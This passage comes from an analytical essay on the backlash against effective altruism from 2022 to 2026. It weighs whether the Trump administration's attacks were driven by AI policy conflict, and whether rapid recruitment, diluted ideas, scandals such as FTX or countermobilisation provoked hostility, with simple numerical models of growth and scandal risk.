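Forlini reported that some people thought the attacks could destroy an emerging agreement between the parties on AI rules. If the attacks had blocked binding federal rules, a proposal with good prospects in early September would probably have lost support afterwards, its former supporters would probably have cited effective altruism, and lawmakers would probably have avoided groups such as METR. The voluntary accord and the lack of a federal law fit this explanation, but the hearing and the busy meetings don't. At the hearing, Josh Hawley, a very conservative Republican senator, displayed a slide about the Hugging Face attack.

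The timing also fits badly. In May, four months before the slogan about Americanism, the administration backed away from one federal AI measure after Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump. Trump said he had postponed it because he "didn't like certain aspects of it", and a source told Axios that it was "just something doomers wanted". The memo also failed to shut Amodei out. Within a week after the memo became public, Trump had dinner with him and signed an accord with his company. The campaign may have helped keep the accord voluntary, but Trump had rejected a slowdown before the memo was written.

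Others suspected that the attacks had backfired. Forlini wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since they began, and asked whether the administration had given effective altruism "the biggest platform it's ever had". If so, the attacks should have increased concern about AI and led more people to know and like the movement. The polls show that the administration did not persuade most Americans that AI risk was a hoax, but they cannot establish that the attacks increased concern, because Coxon's post and the news about hacking came first. The Economist's cover and AFP's interviews gave the movement publicity, some of it unfavourable. Its effect on public opinion of effective altruism is unknown, because the polls about the movement itself date from before the campaign.

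It is more likely that the campaign grew out of a policy conflict that would have happened under any name. In that case the same people should have made similar attacks before September, including on opponents with no connection to the movement, and there are several examples:

- Vice President J. D. Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that companies asking for regulation wanted to crush their competitors.
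- In March a federal judge halted the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*.
- In July a top Pentagon official attacked the views on regulation of Dean Ball, who worked for OpenAI and had helped to write Trump's own AI plan, as reported in Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

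The administration was open to some regulation of AI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described it in May as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Two weeks later, Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that most people in the White House still preferred light regulation. Officials disagreed about how much control was compatible with beating China and keeping the stock market up, a dispute that did not depend on effective altruism.

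Effective altruism gave Trump's allies a single label for Anthropic, METR, student groups, shrimp welfare work and the donors behind them. A policy conflict does not explain why they chose that name. Without the label, they could still have called Amodei a Democrat and a "doomer", as the second document more or less did, but they would have found it harder to make researchers who had never worked for him look like part of the same operation.

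## Does rapid recruitment provoke backlash?

Effective altruists have argued since at least 2015 that a movement can make enemies by growing carelessly. If they are right, slower growth might have spared the movement some of the hostility of 2022 to 2026, and CEA's return to growth could bring more. But the warning covers several dangers, and slower recruitment would reduce some much more than others. Recruiters can pressure students, publicity can distort ideas, a bigger membership can include more people who cause scandals, and influence can lead others to organise against the movement.

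### A growth model with opponents in it

*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) describes people by how much they know about a movement (awareness) and how favourably they see it, or would see it if they knew more (inclination). People who know a lot about the movement become members if they like it and opponents if they dislike it, and both groups influence everyone who is undecided. A campaign can therefore create both members and opponents.

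Cotton-Barratt compared two ways of growing a movement. Publicity, such as a stunt that newspapers report, reaches many people without making them like the movement more. Advocacy, such as a persuasive newspaper article, reaches fewer people but improves their opinion. Publicity works better if nearly everyone who learns about the movement will eventually support it, because then only the timing matters. But if society will stay divided, as it has over abortion, the movement can change how many supporters it ends up with, so advocacy works better. He thought effective altruism would probably remain controversial, so he favoured advocacy.

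He gave the example of a movement that has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will eventually have a million. A controversial opportunity would bring in 300 people, a month's growth, but put off 1 per cent of potential supporters. At the movement's current size that is only 100 people, so it looks like a bargain. At full size it is 10,000 people. Over the twenty years after the movement stops growing, the effects are roughly:

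- Gain from growing a month sooner: 990,000 people × 1/12 of a year = 82,500 years of work
- Loss from a smaller movement: 10,000 people × 20 years = 200,000 years of work

The controversy destroys more than twice as much work as it creates, but only if people stay offended for a long time. If the effect wore off about eight years (82,500 ÷ 10,000) after the movement reached full size, the gain and the loss would be equal.

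Cotton-Barratt also roughly estimated, using numbers he said were "basically pulled out of my head", that persuading one person to join was worth $300,000 of charitable work and noticeably improving one person's opinion was worth $150,000. If noticeably worsening someone's opinion does $150,000 of harm, a talk that recruits one student and puts off three others does more harm than good.

The movement has since grown far more slowly than he expected. He started from 3,000 members and a gain of 10 a day, which would have added over 25,000 people by 2022, but The Economist doubts there were ever more than 10,000 active members. If the movement will never be very large, a recruit and a good impression are both worth less than he thought. He also assumed that members cause most of the growth, and warned that a new technology or a political event could change the calculation, as ChatGPT did for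 AI safety. In 2017 he added that large movements are harder to coordinate, and that some problems may need only a small community of well-placed people.

His political advice has held up better. He wrote that a small group with no opposition may influence policy more than a larger group with vocal opponents, so causes that depend on policy should be especially careful to avoid creating opponents. He therefore told members to avoid needless controversy, follow social norms and win over respected communicators early.

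In the Salon commentary of September 2022, Torres quoted even this advice as evidence that the movement relied on marketing and manipulation. The evidence is weak, because most campaigns try to win over respected people. But discussing in public how to make a movement likeable will sometimes put people off, though hiding the discussion would look worse.

### Ideas that lose something on the way

Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, explained that CEA had become sceptical of the mass media because of concerns about fidelity, or how accurately an idea reaches the next person. When people hear about effective altruism, they usually hear the words correctly but miss the reasoning and the qualifications.

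Vaughan judged a way of spreading ideas by how many ideas it can carry, how deeply it can treat them, how much useful feedback it allows, and whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four. Long personal conversations and conferences lasting several days do well.

Earning to give is his main example. The full argument depends on whether somebody else would have done the same job, what a person is best at and which skills they would gain. Newspapers shortened it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." 80,000 Hours encouraged this by promoting earning to give heavily as a marketing strategy. MacAskill later wrote, in an article Torres quoted in Salon, that giving the idea so much prominence may have been a mistake.

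Vaughan also discussed dilution, in which an idea weakens as it spreads. Effective altruists call a cause "high impact" only if it passes their tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. After enough retelling, people might use the phrase for any cause with some evidence and a few plausible projects. Vaughan was unsure how serious this danger was.

The EA Forum's *Value of movement growth* describes the related danger that many newcomers with the same interest may gradually turn the whole movement towards it, even if each of them understands effective altruism's ideas perfectly.

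The fidelity model is better at explaining how publicity misleads people than how it makes them hostile. It assumes that many people would like effective altruism if they understood it properly. Rethink Priorities found that most Americans liked a short description of it, but a fuller account would include shrimp welfare and the interests of digital minds, which many people find strange. Torres complained that MacAskill had made longtermism sound too ordinary. A more accurate account would have answered that complaint but might have put off other readers.

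Some misunderstandings are also more harmful than others. Someone with a crude understanding of effective giving may still donate to a good malaria charity, but someone who concludes that a good cause justifies reckless gambles with other people's money could do enormous damage. Publicity for charitable giving can therefore be simpler than publicity for risky ways of earning money to donate.

### The dispute over spending and recruitment in 2022

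By 2022 the movement had enough money to grow much faster, and members began to argue about the consequences. One, who had lived on about $12,000 a year after university, wrote in *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* that it felt surreal to be able to apply for a salary five times as high.

In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, Rosenfeld (2022) thought most of the new spending was probably worthwhile but worried about how it looked and how it affected people's thinking. Members who had once felt uncomfortable in expensive restaurants now belonged to groups that provided free weekly dinners. Organisers also offered students free retreats and flights to conferences. Rosenfeld had recently been answering objections to this spending more often than objections to the movement's ideas. Some of the complaints about spending came from committed members,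 so he feared the movement would lose the people who took its talk of using money well most seriously.

Rosenfeld also feared that money would make it harder to think honestly. A first-year student who started a longtermist group could get paid work, travel and almost any resources the group needed, and so had little reason to examine longtermism critically. Several organisers told him that they weren't convinced by longtermism but pursued the funding anyway. He had also heard people discuss, perhaps jokingly, whether to pretend to be effective altruists for a free trip.

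Some readers thought frugality had put people off too. One had taken the movement's earlier reluctance to spend as a sign that members weren't serious about their ideals. Another, who hired people, said candidates asked why the salary wasn't higher more often than they asked why it was so high. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours noted that frugality had been a hard-to-fake signal of altruism, and that the movement needed other signals, such as giving away at least a tenth of one's income.

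MacAskill replied that the movement needed "judicious ambition". He agreed that extravagance could drive away morally serious people, and called a bad reputation one of the leading threats to the community's existence. But he thought it more likely to fail by attempting too little. As an example, he considered spending $200 to send someone on a retreat. If there were more than a one in 500,000 chance that this person would go on to donate $100 million, the expected donations would exceed the cost:

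$100,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = $200

The calculation leaves out the chance of recruiting someone who does great harm. If the retreat were equally likely to produce a donor whose misconduct cost the movement $100 million, the expected gain would be zero. MacAskill discussed harmful projects separately and thought the community was handling that risk fairly well. He also warned that funding could fall sharply if FTX crashed. He praised Bankman-Fried for driving a Toyota Corolla, but this modest choice of car did not reflect how Bankman-Fried treated his customers' money.

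*Bad omens in current community building* (Hawking, 2022) criticises how effective altruism groups recruit. Hawking was already interested in effective altruism when he arrived at university. The local group offered a walk with a committee member, who would explain the ideas and give career advice, and this reminded him of student religious groups. Other students told him that the movement wanted to trick him into signing away his future income, and he stayed away. He also objected to organisers who read from a script when introducing the movement or kept records of conversations in a database without asking.

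Hawking thought the targets set by the people in charge of recruitment caused much of this. Organisers could easily count "highly engaged" effective altruists, but not people who left after one talk and warned their friends. He imagined two students at an introductory session. Alice questions the assumptions, gets no good answer and loses interest. Bob wants a purpose and new friends, and is delighted. An organiser who needs to report more engaged members will spend time on Bob. If many groups do this, the movement fills with people like Bob and loses people like Alice, who would have found its mistakes.

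This is a plausible account of the incentives, but the evidence comes mostly from Hawking and his friends. James, who worked at the Global Challenges Project, replied that most student groups were small, somewhat chaotic and not very good at optimising for anything. He saw little sign that organisers focused on the number of engaged members. The suspicion also predates the boom. Someone who was starting the Yale group in 2014, with no connection to the wider movement, often met the same fear that it wanted to trick people out of their income. Asking students to give away a tenth of their earnings can sound like a scam even without pressure from recruiters.

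A former president of Columbia University's group gave a more detailed account in *University EA groups need fixing*. Three months after getting involved, the student flew to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat, where nearly everyone said AI safety was the most important cause. The student knew too little to disagree, came home committed to AI safety, and soon became president. The essay argues that five days of confident talk in an unfamiliar place, with no time to look for counterarguments, can make people accept ideas they haven't properly considered. The author also called the pay for organising the group "outrageous" and expected the campus newspaper to attack the group if it found out.

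The essay admits that it may overstate how much organisers influence people, since many who became highly engaged already had similar views. In one course the author taught, only two of five participants chose AI safety as the most pressing problem. Persuading people this quickly at a retreat is still a reputational risk, because anyone who later changes their mind may feel deceived.

One experienced commenter suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, so that effective altruism could remain a question with several possible answers. Much of that separation has since happened, as the numbers of student AI safety groups show. Separation makes recruitment more open about its purpose, but it doesn't by itself remove the pressure, because an AI safety retreat could use the same methods.

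### Four ways to make enemies

These arguments describe three ways in which growth could bring hostility: pressure on recruits, diluted ideas and scandals. Countermobilisation, in which people organise against a movement because its influence threatens them, makes a fourth. Each one should leave different evidence behind:

| Cause of hostility | What makes it worse | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|
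| Pressure on recruits | Numerical targets, intense retreats, inexperienced organisers | Complaints from students and former members |
| Diluted ideas | Publicity that leaves out the reasoning | Attacks on views that few members hold |
| Scandals | More members and donors, or weaker checks on them | Hostility that follows misconduct |
| Countermobilisation | Visible influence over something that others value | Opposition from threatened groups, even if membership is flat |

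An example with invented numbers shows how size affects the risk of scandal. Suppose each member has a 1 in 20,000 chance every year of causing a scandal that damages the whole movement. If members act independently, the chance of at least one such scandal in a year is:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^number of members

The estimated risk is about 22 per cent for a movement of 5,000 members, 39 per cent for 10,000 and 63 per cent for 20,000. A movement of 20,000 faces the same risk whether it took two years or twenty to reach that size.

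The speed of recruitment matters only if it weakens screening and oversight. Hawking noted that if the movement doubled every year, half its members would have belonged for less than a year. At 25 per cent annual growth, the share would be a fifth (25 ÷ 125) if nobody left. Suppose newcomers are twice as likely as other members to cause a scandal because fewer people know them well. In a movement of 10,000, the yearly risk of a scandal would rise from 39 per cent with no newcomers to 45 per cent if a fifth of members were new, and to 53 per cent if half were. Both increases would be smaller than the increase from doubling the membership.

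A major donor is a far larger risk than an ordinary member. If an ordinary member has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of causing a scandal, a donor with a 1 in 50 chance would add as much risk as 400 members. The damage would also be greater, because a donor's fall can end grants and embarrass everyone who praised the donor. A movement could therefore reduce its risk more by investigating a handful of donors than by turning away hundreds of students.

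A movement can provoke organised opposition without any misconduct. The sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argued in a 1996 article that countermovements tend to appear when a movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group can find political allies. The size of the membership isn't one of these conditions, so a small movement with money and access to officials could provoke organised opposition, while a large hobby club that threatens nobody would not.

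### What slower growth would have changed

Slower recruitment would probably not have prevented the FTX scandal. Bankman-Fried became an effective altruist as a student in the early 2010s, when the movement was still small. Leaders needed to investigate the early warnings about him, and stricter admission to student groups would not have helped.

Slower spending would have reduced the damage. If the movement had taken longer to test whether FTX's money was dependable, fewer organisations would have relied on it and fewer applicants would have lost promised grants. The movement might also have been slower to celebrate Bankman-Fried as proof that earning to give worked. Some members saw the general danger in time. In an April 2022 reply to Rosenfeld, one proposed outside reviews of organisations, more accountability for senior people, and great caution about funding or hiring people of bad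 character, however useful they seemed. The proposal was mainly about people who received money, but the movement needed to be just as cautious about its donors.

The scandal hurt effective altruism's image more because the movement's ideas had been diluted. Bankman-Fried's life fitted the simple version of earning to give so well that his fraud seemed to discredit the idea. That version came from publicity that began about a decade earlier, so slower growth in 2021 and 2022 would have come too late to prevent it. The complaints of Hawking and the Columbia president show that some people already distrusted the movement for putting pressure on students, but that pressure does not explain the scandal.

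The policy disputes of 2023 to 2025 are the best evidence against blaming rapid recruitment for the backlash. CEA's programmes shrank in 2023 and 2024, yet hostility to effective altruism grew in Washington and Silicon Valley. Critics complained about Open Philanthropy's fellows in Congress, RAND's role in Biden's executive order and Sam Altman's dismissal. These complaints concerned influence and did not depend on how many students had joined that year.

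The idea of countermobilisation fits these disputes well. The fellowships and the executive order were signs of the movement's success, proposed rules on AI threatened companies and their investors, and its opponents had an early political ally in Senator Ted Cruz. Leading the Future, the industry's network of political committees, was a particularly clear case of organised opposition.

However, growth may still have contributed to the backlash, even though membership was flat. Influence takes time to build, and some of the people working on AI policy in 2023 had joined the movement years earlier. The AI safety workforce also nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, and critics may have been reacting to that growth and calling the field effective altruism. If so, slower growth in AI safety might have delayed the opposition, but it would also have left fewer experts available when Congress began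 to ask for advice.

Being more open would have required a much smaller sacrifice than recruiting more slowly. Horizon could have kept every fellow and made sure that each congressional office knew who was paying the fellows. Jeff Alstott of RAND could have published his licensing proposal. These steps wouldn't have satisfied companies that opposed regulation, but they would have removed the most reasonable of their complaints.

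CEA's programmes were growing again by the autumn of 2026, so the timing of the Trump administration's attacks is more consistent with a reaction to recruitment. The content of the attacks, however, was a response to calls to slow AI development. The memo by Trump's adviser did refer to an "AI-doom pipeline", but it criticised the beliefs this pipeline produced and the people those beliefs served, and did not mention students feeling manipulated.

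The slogan "shrimp over families" came from an opponent with every reason to simplify, so it is not a good example of diluted ideas, although it leaves out all the reasoning and most of the movement's work. Even if CEA communicated only through long conversations and conferences, its opponents would still write slogans like this. Avoiding the mass media may make it easier for them to simplify, because most people then have no other description of the movement to compare with theirs.

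If the movement had grown more slowly before 2026, its opponents would have had fewer people and organisations to connect. The Hugging Face attack would probably still have happened, and some people inside AI companies would still have called for a slowdown. Restrictions on AI development would still have threatened investors and the officials who wanted to beat China. To avoid such opposition altogether, AI safety advocates would have had to stop influencing policy, which was one of their main reasons for recruiting people.

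### The case for growing fast

Some members think the movement has been far too cautious. *Making Effective Altruism Enormous* argues that success means the wider world adopting the movement's ideas and pursuing its goals, and that by this standard the movement is at least a thousand times too small. *Growing effective altruism* adds that the movement lacks money and skilled people. It cites estimates that each dollar spent on Giving What We Can brings in about $6 for effective charities, and that each dollar spent on the German group effektiv-spenden brings in over $13.

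With more donors, the movement would be much less likely to lose all its funding at once, but it would face bad publicity more often. Suppose one donor supplies all the money and has a 2 per cent chance each year of a ruinous scandal. If ten independent donors with the same risk each supplied a tenth, the yearly chance of at least one scandal would rise to 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10), but a single scandal would cost the movement only a tenth of its funding.

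Ordinary members are unlikely to provide this independence soon. If each donor gave $5,000 a year, the figure Cotton-Barratt used for an average member, replacing the $150 million that one Coefficient Giving team gave away in 2025 would take 30,000 donors, three times the movement's estimated peak membership. A few more very rich donors could provide that independence sooner, but many of the most likely candidates made their money at Anthropic. They share risks because their wealth depends on the same company, and their donations would give critics more reason to accuse the movement of serving Anthropic's interests.

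Most effective altruists lean left, so recruiting more conservatives would also make it harder to dismiss the movement as a Democratic project, and would add people who could defend it to conservatives. Growth helps with this only if the newcomers differ from existing members, and hbesceli worried that people who already agree are the easiest to recruit.

hbesceli also rejects CEA's claim that growth is "Community Building 101" and thinks it describes start-ups better. In hbesceli's experience, many long-standing members have little to do with the community, partly because its programmes are designed to bring people in and move them towards high-impact jobs. A movement that wants more defenders might therefore do better to give experienced members a reason to stay. They know its ideas and its faults, and can answer a hostile colleague more convincingly than someone who joined last month.

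The strongest reason to recruit quickly is that advanced AI may be close. Cotton-Barratt's warning about the controversial recruitment drive depended on benefits decades away, and he accepted that awareness matters more when early work is much more valuable than later work. If only the next five years count, the drive's 300 recruits would contribute 1,500 years of work, while losing 1 per cent of the current 10,000 members would remove 500. Even with slightly slower recruitment afterwards, the drive would still produce a net gain.

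A short deadline also makes some recruits less useful. Members usually take years to become fully engaged, so a student who discovers AI safety in late 2026 may not do their best work until the 2030s. Opponents can act much faster, as the administration did within days of Amodei's essay. If the next few years are decisive, AI safety needs people who can already run an organisation or draft a law. Hawking listed policy experts and managers among the people the movement most needed, and thought they were especially likely to walk away from hurried recruiters.
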